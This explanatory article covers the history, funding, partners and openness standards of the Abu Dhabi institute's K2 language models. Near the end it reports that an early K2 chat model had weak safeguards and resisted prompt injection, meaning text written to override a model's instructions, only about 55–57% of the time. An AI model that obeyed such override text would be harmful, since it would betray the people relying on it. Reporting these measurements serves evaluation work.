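# The Institute of Foundation Models and its K2 language models, from K2-65B to K2 Horizon

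## What are the K2 models, and what must a reader know to follow their history?

K2 Horizon is a set of six large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a research laboratory of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released it on 3 September 2026. Eric Xing, the university's president, founded the institute. Many companies let anyone download their finished models. K2 Horizon is unusual because IFM also undertook to publish the code, training data and methodology (MBZUAI, 2026). MBZUAI called it the largest fully open release in the history of AI. Xing told Reuters that the institute wanted "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

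The K2 line began in May 2024 with a single model, K2-65B. Its history is hard to follow without about a dozen technical terms, several of which are needed just to explain the name of the largest of the six models, K2-Horizon-375B-A23B.

### What "375B-A23B" means

The "375B" stands for 375 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report that IFM's K2 Team published in November, gives download sizes of 758 gigabytes for the largest model, the 375B, and 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest, the 0.9B, or about two bytes per parameter. Models with more parameters can generally handle more complex reasoning, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), but they also take up more memory. The 375B needs a server with several processors, while IFM designed the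 0.9B for devices like watches and glasses.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short stretches of text. A token is often a whole common word and otherwise a fragment, so a model might treat "open" as one token and "reproducibility" as three. The five larger K2 Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. For each token, a model stores one row of parameters for input and another for output. IFM leaves these rows out of the sizes in its model names, so the "3.7B" model actually stores 5.1 billion parameters. In the 0.9B model, the full vocabulary would have added about 770 million parameters to the other 880 million. IFM gave that model a vocabulary of only 64,256 tokens, which means the same text is split into more tokens.

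Developers count training text in tokens too. K2-65B was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and four of the K2 Horizon models on 22 trillion. Developers also measure the context window in tokens. This is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including its own answer. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists a window of 512K tokens. In the first stage of training, the window was 8,192 tokens. Four tokens usually make roughly three English words, so the window grew from about 6,000 words, the length of an article, to nearly 400,000, the length of four or five novels.

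The "A" in "375B-A23B" stands for "active": of its 375 billion parameters, the model uses about 23 billion for any one token. It is a mixture of experts (MoE). Most of its layers contain 192 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. One further expert always runs. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE therefore needs the memory of a large model but does roughly the arithmetic of a much smaller one. Within K2 Horizon, the dense 32B model takes up less than a tenth of the disk space of the 375B-A23B but uses more parameters for each token.

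### How IFM builds a model

Training begins with parameters that encode nothing useful. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. After "The capital of the Emirates is Abu", the right prediction is "Dhabi", and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Dhabi" more likely. According to *K2-Horizon*, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and accounts for most of the computing. The developers pre-trained the 375B model on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, more selective body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the 375B model, while the developers lengthen the context window.

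A model at this point can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers call it a base model, and anyone who can download one can build on it. Post-training trains it to follow instructions and work through tasks, and IFM uses two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate worked examples, such as a maths problem with its full solution. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives it the problem without the solution. The model makes several attempts, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

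To build K2 Think, the institute's first reasoning model, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025, *K2-Think*) fine-tuned a base model on long written-out chains of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can verify. For K2 Horizon, an attempt may be a whole job in a software sandbox, a series of web searches or a conversation with a simulated customer.

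Throughout training, the developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. The public gets the last checkpoint or a blend of late ones, but earlier ones are useful for research. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on K2-65B, describes two sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. The developers let the damaged run continue for a few steps before resuming from an earlier checkpoint, and they published the checkpoints from those steps for anyone who wants to study why such jumps happen. They also uploaded 140 checkpoints from the ordinary run. Each takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and they lacked the storage to upload more.

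Much of the training text is now synthetic data, which is text written by other models, called teacher models. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the institute's 70-billion-parameter model, describes an example. The developers had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model from the French company Mistral, write questions and answers based on web documents. This produced roughly 950 billion words, compared with 3.5 trillion words of English web text. For K2 Horizon, the synthetic part of the pre-training data reached about 10 trillion tokens. Teacher models also matter because MBZUAI has described some K2 models as "sovereign", and that description is hard to assess without knowing whose models wrote the synthetic data.

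Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. MBZUAI often cites Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025), which announced K2-V2, reported that the model matched the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 83% on the hardest puzzles, with eight people. If test questions were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model may be recalling answers instead of working them out, and its score will be too high. Whether outsiders can check for contamination depends on what the developer has published.

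### Three degrees of access

The least access a developer can offer is through a chat website or an API, which lets other people's software send text to the developer's machines and receive the answer. Customers can use the model and test how it behaves, but they cannot look inside it and have no say if the developer changes or withdraws it. Reuters notes that closed developers like OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models for download or disclose the data and techniques behind them.

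Open weights are the next step up, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrates. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 but withheld the weights until 27 July. Until then, developers could not independently inspect, modify or run the model, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The released weights total 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and seven providers were soon offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model privately, fine-tune it on their own documents and keep the copy permanently, but the licence may still set limits. Moonshot, for example, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months.

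A model's weights do not contain a usable record of how the developer made them. The Korean company SK Telecom publishes its own large model under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows free commercial use, and the accompanying page, *A.X K2*, describes the training data in some detail. But about 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean web text came from the company's own collection, which it does not share, so nobody outside the company can search that text for benchmark questions.

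A fully open model comes with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. This is the standard of LLM360, the open-science project in which the K2 line began. Outsiders can search the data for contamination, or compare checkpoints to see when an ability appeared. *K2-V2* also notes that a company that trains a model further on its own material risks weakening older abilities, and that access to the original training data lets it guard against this by mixing some of that data in.

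In principle an outsider could also repeat the entire training run, but few will. Training K2-65B, a modest model by the standards of 2026, took 480 Nvidia A100 processors, according to MBZUAI's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024). So for most people, full openness is probably much more useful for checking and reusing parts of the work than for rebuilding a model from scratch.

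People use "open source" for both kinds of downloadable model, so the term doesn't reliably distinguish them. The Beijing Municipal Government called Kimi K3 open source in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), but Willison notes with approval that Moonshot itself sticks to "open weight".

### The K2 line, with dates

| Date | Release | Size | Base model | Who released it |
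|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 May 2024 | K2-65B | 65B, dense | None | LLM360 and MBZUAI, with Petuum |
| 9 September 2025 | K2 Think | 32B | Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | IFM and G42 |
| 5 December 2025 | K2-V2 | 70B, dense | None | IFM |
| 27 January 2026 | K2 Think V2 | 70B | K2-V2 | IFM, G42 and Cerebras |
| 3 September 2026 | K2 Horizon | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B-A4B and 375B-A23B | None | IFM |
| November 2026 | K2 Horizon technical report | Covers all six models | – | IFM |

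"None" in the fourth column means the developers trained the model from scratch. Petuum is a software company whose head of engineering, Hector Liu, led the development of K2-65B and now directs IFM's laboratory in Silicon Valley. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Cerebras is an American maker of AI chips.

Sources differ by a day on two of the launch dates. LLM360's *Introducing K2-65B* (2024) is dated 29 May, and the university's announcement followed on 30 May. MBZUAI announced K2-V2 on 5 December 2025, but MBZUAI's *K2-V2* (2025), an article published two weeks later, gives 6 December. The other launch dates come from the announcements of K2 Think (MBZUAI, 2025) and K2 Think V2 (MBZUAI, 2026).

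K2 Think was built on an open-weight model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, so IFM could publish its own additions but not the data used to train the base model. IFM built K2 Think V2 on its own K2-V2 instead, and MBZUAI called it the first K2 Think to be open from end to end.

The technical report has its own row because IFM did not publish everything in September. On its page for the 375B model, IFM offered the final checkpoint and promised to release the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the training code later. The 32B model first appeared as a "Stage1" checkpoint, with the final version to follow, according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*. By November the K2 Team was listing 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data.

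### Other models called K2

A search for "K2" will mostly return Moonshot's Kimi models, which are unrelated to the Abu Dhabi ones. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, fourteen months after K2-65B, and followed it with Kimi K3. The easiest version to confuse is Moonshot's K2 Thinking, which came out in November 2025, two months after IFM's K2 Think, according to Crypto Briefing's *Moonshot AI Ships Kimi K2.7-Code*. The sizes can also be confused, because Moonshot's K2 models have about 32 billion *active* parameters out of a trillion, while K2 Think has 32 billion in total.

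SK Telecom introduced another model with K2 in its name, A.X K2, on 29 July 2026 (Money Today, 2026), five weeks before K2 Horizon came out. A.X K2 is an MoE with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and the "K2" marks it as the successor to the company's A.X K1.

IFM's own naming is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues call K2-65B "K2 Diamond". The K2-V2 report mostly calls its model "K2", and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) often drops the "V2", so sometimes only the size reliably identifies a model. The name seems to come from the mountain. A sample prompt from LLM360 for K2-Chat, the conversational version of K2-65B, describes the model as named after the second-highest peak on Earth.

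## Who runs, pays for and supplies the institute?

The university launched IFM on 22 May 2025, a year after the first K2 model, to continue the K2 line alongside other research. The state pays for the university, but it is much less clear how much of that money reaches IFM. The most informative figure on the university's spending comes from Cerebras, one of its suppliers.

### A state university and its president

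The United Arab Emirates adopted a national strategy in 2017 that aimed to make it a world leader in AI by 2031. In 2019 it announced a graduate AI university, named after Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and now the country's president. The university began teaching in January 2021 with 78 students and 11 faculty. By February 2025 it had nearly 400 students and 80 faculty, some of them part-time, according to Sifted's *How the ‘Stanford of the Middle East’ is attracting top European researchers* (2025).

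Professors at MBZUAI do not have to compete for grants. Each receives research money, up to a cap that depends on seniority, to spend on staff and equipment. Xing told Sifted that academics elsewhere write 20 proposals to get one funded, and that MBZUAI's salaries are competitive even with industry's. Semafor reports that the government also gives every student a full scholarship.

Xing has been president since January 2021. He was born in Shanghai, studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and earned doctorates in molecular biology at Rutgers and computer science at Berkeley. In 2004 he joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he is still a professor. His research has covered statistical machine learning, its uses in genetics, and systems that spread machine learning over many computers.

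Xing co-founded Petuum in 2016, and it raised 93 million dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank a year later. Computer Weekly describes him as the company's founder, chairman and chief scientist. Petuum later helped build K2-65B, so the K2 line began as a joint project of MBZUAI, the university Xing runs, and a company he had co-founded. MBZUAI lets its faculty hold positions elsewhere. Xing co-founded another company, GenBio AI, in 2024 and is its chief scientist.

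Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak chairs the university's board of trustees. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, also helps oversee the university as a board member. Both men belong to Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, as MBZUAI noted when it announced K2 Think. The university built that model and announced it jointly with G42.

### Three laboratories

The launch was held at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. MBZUAI (2025) described IFM as consisting of a new laboratory in nearby Sunnyvale and two previously announced ones in Abu Dhabi and Paris. The invitation called the Californian site MBZUAI's "US base of operations" for research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. IFM has separate teams for model architecture, training methods, evaluation and safety. The university also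 mentioned international advisory boards as a safeguard, but did not name their members.

Hector Liu directs the Silicon Valley laboratory. Neither the launch announcement nor the K2 Horizon announcement names a head for Abu Dhabi or Paris.

They don't divide the staff by office either, so it is difficult to judge how much of K2 Horizon's development happened in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 MBZUAI wrote that IFM's spread of offices "places frontier model development in the UAE" while drawing on talent elsewhere. That may be right, but the only laboratory director it names works in California.

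### What the university spends

Neither announcement gives IFM's budget or total number of employees. The university had 84 faculty and more than 200 postdoctoral and other researchers across all departments in 2025. The announcements of K2 Think and K2 Think V2 do not specify what G42 or Cerebras contributed in money, staff or machines.

Cerebras, which went public in May 2026, reported in its prospectus that 62% of its 2025 revenue of $510.0 million came from MBZUAI. That is about $316 million, or roughly $4 million for each member of the faculty. At least half of it must have been for hardware, because Cerebras sold only about $152 million in cloud and other services to all its customers combined. The company attributes the year's growth in hardware sales mainly to MBZUAI's demand for systems installed at its own site.

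Cerebras booked the 316 million as revenue, but MBZUAI may have paid more or less than that in cash that year. MBZUAI and G42 had both made large advance payments for systems. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI accounted for 77.9% of the money customers still owed Cerebras.

The customer is the whole university, and K2-65B had been trained on Nvidia processors, so this sum should not be treated as the cost of the K2 models. Jais 2, an Arabic model that IFM built with Cerebras and G42's subsidiary Inception, is a clearer example of a model trained on Cerebras machines, according to a company statement on Business Wire.

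MBZUAI's purchases are also hard to separate from G42's. Cerebras says the two count as related parties under American accounting rules. In 2024 G42 alone brought in 85% of the chipmaker's revenue. In 2025 its share fell to 24%, but MBZUAI became the larger buyer and the two together made up 86%, leaving Cerebras about as dependent on Abu Dhabi as before.

Accounts differ on who owns the research results. Semafor reports that the government keeps any intellectual property developed on the campus. Xing told Sifted that the university has an interest in the intellectual property of its spin-off companies but doesn't insist on keeping it, and decides case by case. Both could be true if the state owns the rights by default and sometimes gives them up. The question matters little to users of K2 Horizon because the models are under the Apache 2.0 licence whoever owns them.

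### What the partners do

G42's role in the K2 models is the hardest to determine. In a Fortune column, *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, Goldman (2025) calls G42 a state-backed AI conglomerate. G42 put its name to the announcements of K2 Think and K2 Think V2, but in the K2 Think announcement Xing credited IFM with developing the model. The K2 Horizon announcement does not mention G42.

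G42 works with the university on models for languages other than English, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. EnterpriseAM's summary of a Bloomberg profile of the university lists support for research at G42 and at Edge, an Emirati defence group, among the university's goals.

Cerebras is both a supplier and a publicity partner. It sells computers to MBZUAI, each built around a single chip the size of a dinner plate, and helps maintain them. It also runs K2 models for the public on its own machines, which is called serving or inference. When K2 Think came out, MBZUAI promised 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras later joined IFM and G42 in announcing K2 Think V2. MBZUAI, which makes the K2 models, was Cerebras's largest customer in 2025, so Cerebras has a commercial interest in praising the models.

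G42 has also been a shareholder in Cerebras, though its stake has changed several times. On 22 December 2025, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that G42 no longer appeared on the chipmaker's list of investors. That month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, followed by another in April 2026. G42 used both in full, buying about 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. At the $185 a share that the public paid in May, they were worth about $650 million.

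The other three partners, Compass, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the cloud company Nebius, have a narrower role. MBZUAI lists them, along with Cerebras, as the services through which customers can use K2 Horizon over an API. The announcement does not say who pays whom. IFM can make the models available without these companies, but most customers lack the hardware to run the 375B model themselves.

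### American chips, American licences

MBZUAI buys its Cerebras systems outright, so it owns at least some of the computing power available to it. The K2 models may have been trained on other machines, however. The announcements of K2 Think, K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon leave out who owned the machines used to train those models.

Since October 2023 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export certain advanced chips to the UAE and some other countries. Cerebras has obtained licences to ship its CS-2 and CS-3 computers, and the future CS-4, to G42 and MBZUAI. Under these licences, seller and buyer must meet strict security requirements meant to prevent diversion or misuse of the technology. If either fails to comply, the US government can revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines.

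American policy has been moving in the UAE's favour. In May 2025 President Trump announced plans to lift chip restrictions on the country, which could greatly speed up AI development there, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI University Aims to Become Stanford of the Gulf* (2025). But a year later Cerebras was still warning investors that the US government might refuse future licences or write new rules because of the attention on AI ambitions in the Middle East.

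MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "sovereign", saying that IFM controlled every stage from the training data to the finished model. That claim, even if accurate, covers only data and software. The university still buys hardware from an American company, under licences that the American government can withdraw. Losing a licence would not affect models that people have already downloaded, but it could make the next ones harder to build.

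### Language models, Arabic and simulated worlds

In its invitation to the launch, MBZUAI described IFM's mission in broad terms, as advancing "the next generation of foundation models" and bringing their benefits to communities worldwide. IFM chose to work on the K2 language models, the Jais models for Arabic, and a world model called PAN. It also adopted LLM360's standard of openness.

At the launch, MBZUAI promised that it would soon update K2-65B, with better reasoning and lower computing needs than many comparable models. But K2 Think, built on an Alibaba base model, came first, and IFM's own successor to K2-65B followed three months later.

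Jais, an Arabic language model, is older than the institute. MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras collaborated on the first version, which came out in 2023. Jais covers Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects. MBZUAI calls it the world's most advanced Arabic language model, though the launch announcement includes no test scores to support this. IFM says its engineers "have contributed to" Jais and two similar models, Nanda for Hindi and Sherkala for Kazakh.

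PAN is the most ambitious of the three. It is a world model, which predicts the next state of a situation from its present state and an action, much as a language model predicts the next token. A robot with a good world model could predict that pulling a box from the bottom of a stack would make the stack fall, and choose a different box before moving its arm. According to MBZUAI, PAN takes in language, video, spatial data and physical actions, and reasons at several levels of detail. A companion system, PAN-Agent, performs tasks such as mathematics and coding in simulated environments.

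Xing argues that a true world model has to support reasoning about cause and effect, so that an AI system can work out the consequences of different actions. He thinks most of what companies call world models can't do this. "Right now people are building pretty video generators and calling them world models," he told Goldman. A video generator can produce a convincing next frame because it has seen many similar frames. Xing made this case in a paper he spent months writing himself, which Goldman considers unusual for someone so senior.

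This standard is reasonable, but it is not clear that PAN meets it. The launch announcement promises "infinite simulations" and high accuracy over long scenarios but gives no measurements. By Xing's own argument, attractive demonstrations would not be enough. A useful test would compare PAN's predictions for actions it had not seen in training with what really happens.

### What the UAE wants from it

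The domestic aim is to build an economy that relies less on oil. The government wants AI to contribute 20% of the country's non-oil GDP by 2031, according to Digital Watch, and the university is supposed to supply the people. Xing has said its purpose is to train people for local employers in energy, health care and government rather than to produce large numbers of academics, Semafor reports. MBZUAI says 70% of its graduates stay in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM, which also describes a wish to depend less on foreign AI companies. The university is also training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents.

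Xing presented the university to Goldman as an "ambassador center" for American research norms, including open source and intellectual freedom, in a country he called a "strong island" of American alignment in the Middle East. He argued that if the United States does not support such institutions, other countries will set the direction. The K2 Think V2 announcement instead celebrated the UAE's technological sovereignty and independence. The two positions are compatible, since a country can want both its own models and good relations with the United States. But Xing's version is well suited to an American audience, whose government controls the supply of chips.

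Goldman's own view is favourable. She sees the UAE as a small state that wants a say in how AI develops but is not trying to win the AI race, and describes it as aligning itself with American-style norms of open research. However, her column is based on an interview with Xing and quotes no one else on the country's aims.

American officials have been more cautious, though they have focused on G42 and the chips rather than on IFM's research. In 2024 Cerebras notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks, about its relationship with G42. G42 was then planning to buy more than 22 million Cerebras shares. Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that the matter was not resolved until March 2025. Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that the G42 connection had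 delayed the chipmaker's listing. The security conditions in the export licences reflect a similar worry that advanced American hardware sent to Abu Dhabi could end up with someone else.

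## What does LLM360 mean by openness, and what did K2-65B show?

IFM took its standard of openness from LLM360, a project about a year and a half older than the institute. Cerebras, Petuum and MBZUAI sponsored the project and announced it on 11 December 2023 (Cerebras, 2023). Most of its researchers worked at Petuum or MBZUAI, and a few at American universities.

### The complaint and the list

In the founding paper, *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) objected that most developers of "open-source" language models published only part of their work, often just the final weights. They compared 14 earlier models on seven items, including training code, checkpoints and data. Developers tended to disclose less about newer and more capable models. The developers of GPT-J, from May 2021, had published all seven items, while those of Mistral and Yi, from late 2023, had published none.

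The paper illustrates the harm with Meta's first LLaMA models. In February 2023 Meta named the models' data sources but did not release the code that processed the data. Other groups assembled similar data and trained their own versions, but these scored lower than LLaMA, and the groups could not tell which missing step was responsible. Researchers who wanted to study how an ability develops during training had to train a model themselves, because they had only the final weights to work from.

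LLM360's answer was a list of what a release should contain:

- the exact pre-training data, with its order and the code that cleaned and filtered it
- the training code and all its settings
- every checkpoint saved during training, with the optimizer states where they exist (running averages that the training program needs to resume a run exactly)
- the logs, including prediction error, hardware statistics and benchmark scores over time

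The "360" in LLM360 refers to openness from all angles and to the 360 checkpoints the team planned for many of its models. The closest earlier project was Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. Its developers trained them on 0.3 trillion tokens, a small amount by 2023 standards.

This first list covered pre-training. The K2-65B team later extended it to fine-tuning data and recipes, which matter because post-training now accounts for much of what a model can do.

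### Amber and Crystal

LLM360 launched with two models of 6.7 billion parameters each. Amber is an English model with the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA 7B. To train it, the team combined several public datasets without further cleaning, shuffled them and split the 1.26 trillion tokens into 360 chunks. They saved a checkpoint after training on each chunk.

Amber averaged 45.2 on four standard benchmarks, against 49.7 for LLaMA 7B. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the gap to data quality and to Meta not disclosing its own data. That is plausible, but they also listed faults in Amber's training. Four chunks of data caused the error calculation to fail, so the team skipped them. Early checkpoints had lower numerical precision than intended. The team also failed to save the optimizer states, so Amber did not fully meet LLM360's own definition of openness. The founding paper's comparison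 table lists Amber as having them, which the K2-65B report corrects in a footnote.

Crystal, also called CrystalCoder, handles English and code. Its developers trained it on about 1.4 trillion tokens using Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that G42 and Cerebras built. They started with ordinary text, then mixed in code, and finished mainly on Python and web programming. They published 143 checkpoints. Crystal averaged 41.7 across language and code tests, ahead of Meta's CodeLlama 7B at 39.9 but behind Mistral 7B at 48.7.

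To demonstrate a use for checkpoints, the LLM360 team measured how Amber's memorization of its training data changed during training, which requires both the checkpoints and the order of the data. They took 1,000 passages from each chunk of training data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage, and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Amber reproduced all 32 for more than 1% of the passages. Checkpoints reproduced text from the most recent chunk best. Memorization of a given chunk then dipped slightly, but rose again as the model trained on other text.

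### What outsiders found in the checkpoints

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), researchers in China, used all 360 Amber checkpoints to study when a model begins to represent distinctions like true and false. They fed labelled sentences to each checkpoint and recorded its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label from those numbers, and tested it on sentences they had held back. With 32 layers per checkpoint, this meant 11,520 probes for each of five topics: truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness to typing errors.

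The probes' accuracy rose early in pre-training and fluctuated after that, so Amber seems to have encoded these distinctions long before training ended. Probes of the middle layers were the most accurate. However, a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information to generate text. The "robustness" task was also easy, since it only required detecting sentences in which some letters had changed case.

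In a second experiment, Qian and colleagues used this information to try to steer AmberChat, the conversational version of Amber. They took the checkpoint from halfway through training, averaged its activations separately for truthful and untruthful examples, and used the difference between the two averages as a "steering vector" *v*. While AmberChat was generating text, they replaced its activations *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the steering. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 37% to 34%.

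A steering vector from AmberChat itself raised truthfulness to 70%, so using the halfway checkpoint had little practical advantage. But a steering vector from a half-trained model worked about as well as one from the finished model, which researchers could not have learned from the final weights alone.

Amber was also one of three models that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pre-training and found that more pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Their main example was OLMo-1B, a small model from another fully open project, and they did not see the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints each from Amber and Crystal to study how the mix of text and code affects the order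 in which abilities appear.

Qian and colleagues published their study before K2-65B came out. The two later groups could have used it but kept to the 7B models, probably in part because K2-65B's checkpoints are so large.

### Building K2-65B

K2-65B followed in May 2024 and was nearly ten times the size of Amber. In the K2-65B report, Liu and colleagues call it the first fully open model of its size. That is true only in a narrow sense, because their own comparison table gives full marks to BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022. However, BLOOM was trained on only 0.34 trillion tokens, so K2-65B was a much better guide to how companies were training large models by 2024.

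K2-65B is a dense model patterned on Meta's LLaMA-65B, with 80 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Each layer has 64 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. To keep the architecture simple, the team left out grouped-query attention, a newer technique in which heads share stored data to save memory.

Training had two stages. According to the model's Hugging Face page, the first used 1.3 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text, made up 47%, and code about 10%. Wikipedia also supplied about 10%, because the team repeated it six times. The second stage added 69 billion tokens, 40% mathematics and 30% code, and lengthened the context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The total is just under the 1.4 trillion tokens that the team usually cites.

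The K2-65B training run took about 100 days on 480 processors. The processors worked in step, so when one failed, they all stopped. Hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare servers ready, replaced the broken server each time and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

### The loss spikes

The sudden jumps in prediction error, or loss spikes, took up more time. Most were harmless. A spike usually comes with a very large gradient, the quantity that determines how far each training step moves the parameters. The team had capped the gradient's size, so a brief spike could not do much damage.

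The report calls two of the spikes "malignant". These lasted more than 100 steps, and during some of those steps the gradients were small, so the cap did not protect the model and it got worse. Going back to earlier checkpoints to deal with the spikes took 30 extra days, which lengthened the run by almost a third.

The report describes how to recognise a malignant spike but does not establish what causes one, so the damaged checkpoints the team published could still be useful for studying the cause.

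### Did it match Llama 2 70B?

LLM360 announced K2-65B as the first fully reproducible model to "outperform Llama 2 70B", an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, and to do so with 35% less compute. A common estimate of training compute multiplies parameters by tokens, which gives 65 billion times 1.4 trillion for K2-65B and 70 billion times 2 trillion for Llama 2, a difference of exactly 35%. Most of the difference comes from using less data. Counting the 30 days spent on loss spikes shrinks the reduction to roughly 15%, though the estimate for Llama 2 leaves out any restarts that Meta needed.

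The claim about performance is weaker. The K2-65B team ran 21 tests on both models with the same code. Averaged by type, the results were:

| Average score | K2-65B | Llama 2 70B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language, reasoning and maths tests | 61.2 | 62.8 | 60.3 |
| 4 code tests | 39.2 | 34.4 | 28.8 |
| 3 medical tests | 62.8 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| All 21 | 57.2 | 57.1 | 53.8 |

K2-65B's average score is 0.09 points higher than Llama 2's, but Llama 2 scored higher on 13 of the 21 tests. The lead also depends on counting two code benchmarks twice, once with a single attempt per problem and once with ten. If each is counted once, using the single-attempt score, Llama 2 leads 58.6 to 58.0. On one of these benchmarks, K2-65B's final checkpoint scored ten points below its best earlier one, so a 0.09-point lead in the average means very little.

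Two claims in the report's introduction don't match its results. It says K2-65B is better than Llama 2 at mathematical reasoning, but Llama 2 scored higher on both maths tests. It also says K2-65B did better on the medical exam MedQA, where Llama 2 led by 56.2 to 53.7. One version of the model's Hugging Face page makes the weaker claim that performance "deviates slightly from Llama's". A fair description is that K2-65B was roughly equal to Llama 2 and better at code.

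That was still an achievement for a fully open model, but Llama 2 was ten months old by then. Meta had released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024, a month before K2-65B came out. The chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 78.6 on MMLU and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B scored 76.9, compared with 63.5 for K2 Chat and 69.1 for an improved version, K2 Chat+. The K2-65B team acknowledged that Llama 3 was better and used this to argue that releasing their own model added no new risk.

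Newer models, including IFM's own, have long since overtaken K2-65B. K2 Horizon's largest model has a context window 64 times as large. By 2026, K2-65B was mainly of interest as a documented training run.

### What the team released

The release included the training code, logs, fine-tuning data and the exact sequence of training data, divided to match the checkpoints. The code and weights are under Apache 2.0. The dataset has a separate open licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the rights to the individual texts in it.

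The main gap is in the checkpoints. The team had uploaded 140 of the 380 they saved, although the report's introduction lists "all intermediate model checkpoints" among the things released. LLM360 had already loosened its wording in *Crystal* (2024), the later paper on that model, where the developers promise "numerous" checkpoints with each release. The 140 checkpoints are plenty for most research, but the founding paper's standard requires more.

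Two online galleries let people without powerful hardware read what the checkpoints wrote. The team used one gallery to follow 1,319 school-level maths problems through 120 checkpoints. Overall accuracy rose almost steadily, but the model seemed to lose the ability to solve some problems. In one, a man eats two fifths of 60 oranges, and the model has to work out what he pays at $10 per orange. All 20 checkpoints in the third of six periods answered correctly, but only one of the last 20 did. In a sample wrong answer, the model calculated two fifths of 60 as 48. The team picked out such cases after seeing the results and called the finding preliminary.

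The release still depended partly on closed models. K2 Chat's fine-tuning data included a million conversations, mostly written by OpenAI's GPT-4, so outsiders can inspect the text but not the model that produced it. The first version of K2 Chat also had weak safeguards. After further safety training, the average share of safe responses across the team's tests rose from 52% to 77%. Resistance to prompt injection, in which a user writes text meant to override the model's instructions, rose only from 55% to 57%.

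### TxT360, a corpus for other models

The team trained K2-65B on existing public datasets because it was still building its own corpus. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) announced the finished corpus in *TxT360* on 7 October 2024. It combines 99 web snapshots from the Common Crawl archive with 14 other sources, including scientific papers, Wikipedia, court opinions, patents and old books. The web text comes to 4.83 trillion tokens and the other sources to about 0.25 trillion.

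The main novelty was global deduplication. The same page often appears in many snapshots, and boilerplate like privacy policies can appear millions of times. The team searched for exact and near copies across all the snapshots and the other sources, and kept one copy of each document. Removing near-copies cut the web text by 80%, according to *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models.

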